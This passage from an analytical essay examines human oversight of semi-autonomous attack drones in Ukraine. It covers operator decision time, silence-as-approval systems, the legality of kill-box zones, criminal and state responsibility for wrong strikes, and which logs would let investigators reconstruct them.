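Critics object that one person supervising several strikes will approve some without examining them. The strength of this objection depends on how fast the requests arrive. The pilots of Lasar's Group spend a few minutes on each bomber, far longer than the 15 seconds of a locked FPV drone's final run. In Swarmer's "seek and hit" mode, the operator picks each target from the drones' video, and 10 or 15 drones may search at once. If all of them find something within the same five minutes, the operator has 20 to 30 seconds for each decision.

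Critics most fear systems that treat an operator's silence as approval. The most automated setting that Cummings and Mitchell tested worked this way, firing unless the participant objected. Nobody has reported such a system in Ukraine, but a unit under pressure could come close to it without changing its software if operators began approving targets out of habit. The rate at which operators reject proposed targets would be good evidence of whether this is happening. A rate close to zero would mean either that the software is excellent or that operators have stopped checking.

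The other objection is that an attack on a zone is not directed at a specific military objective, as Article 51 of Additional Protocol I requires. Some states, including Britain, hold that an area of land, such as a mountain pass that one side needs to cross, can itself be a military objective. A kill box is different because the officer wants to destroy the vehicles inside it and has no interest in the 25 hectares of ground.

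An officer can still meet the legal requirement if everything the software might attack in the area is military. Kupriienko's comparison with a rocket salvo depends on this assumption, which is plausible for a wood the army has watched for days but weak for a road that civilians use. An officer who knows the area contains tanks and one farmhouse also has to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

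### The number of drones and the form of the order

How much an operator has to decide depends more on what the order leaves undecided than on whether they control one drone or five. The table shows how many targets a person looked at before committing the drones.

| Case | Drones | Targets a person looked at first |
|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group, if five bombers attack five targets | 5 | 5 of 5 |
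| Swarmer trench mission, if the operator confirms the target | 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Swarmer trench mission, if the operator gives a standing order | 3 | possibly 0 of 1 |
| Test in 2024, by the maker's account | 10 | none |
| One V2U searching out of contact | 1 | none |

The V2U's operator decides less than the operator of the five bombers, despite having only one drone in the air. Likewise, an operator who lines up five strikes in turn may exercise more judgment than one who assigns three drones to a zone, so limiting the number of drones per operator would restrict the wrong thing. A rule requiring a person to see each target shortly before the attack would allow Lasar's Group to continue its current practice but would forbid the standing order.

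The number of drones still has some effect because it can reduce the time a pilot spends on each target. A pilot with four other bombers waiting may spend one minute on a house that needed four.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

Kupriienko and the Russian government both name the person who assigns the mission. The Russian submission adds that this official needs adequate knowledge of how the system works. In the Zaporizhzhia case, that would be whoever sent a drone to a petrol station in a city, along with any commander who approved it.

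Mako adds the engineers, the manufacturer and the state to the list of those who might be responsible, and thinks that responsibility becomes harder to reconstruct when software selects the target. The difficulty is partly one of proof and partly one of criminal law. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker intentionally directed it at them. An officer who marked a zone in good faith after a careless check may not have intended to attack civilians, and a programmer who trained the software badly almost certainly did not.

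In either case, the state is responsible under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may owe compensation for violations. Neither Ukraine nor Russia could therefore escape responsibility by blaming the software. But compensation between governments does little to make officers check the next zone more carefully, so armies would also need to discipline negligence, which requires knowing what happened.

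| Question after a wrong strike | Record that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a person see the object before the attack? | the operator's video, with the time of the lock or approval |
| Did the drone hit what the person marked? | the picture at the moment of lock, and another drone's film of the impact |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | a log of the link and of any command to abort |
| Did the software choose the object? | the onboard log, the software version and its list of target types |
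| Had anyone checked for civilians? | the written order and the reconnaissance pictures, with their times |

The pilot's equipment can store everything until the link fails. After that, only the drone has a record, and the explosion destroys it. Target lock therefore leaves a gap in the evidence for the period when nobody was in control. Footage from another drone can fill part of this gap by showing whether a car pulled up or a man raised his hands, but it can't show why the software held its course. Bomber drones that fly home can bring back their logs.

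Wreckage sometimes gives outsiders useful evidence, as the unencrypted computer reportedly did after the Zaporizhzhia strike. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to keep Russia from copying it. Outsiders therefore could not examine a Ukrainian module after a wrong strike unless the maker or the army gave them access.

Ukraine's points scheme rewards units for sending in film of a burning tank but not of a burning tractor, so its records will be poorest for the strikes that investigators most need to examine. A cheap improvement would be to save the picture and the time on the pilot's side at every lock, whether or not the strike succeeds. The link still works at that moment, and the picture would show what the pilot believed the target was. A drone that flies without any link sends the pilot no picture, so investigators would have to start from the order,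 the target list and the age of the reconnaissance pictures.
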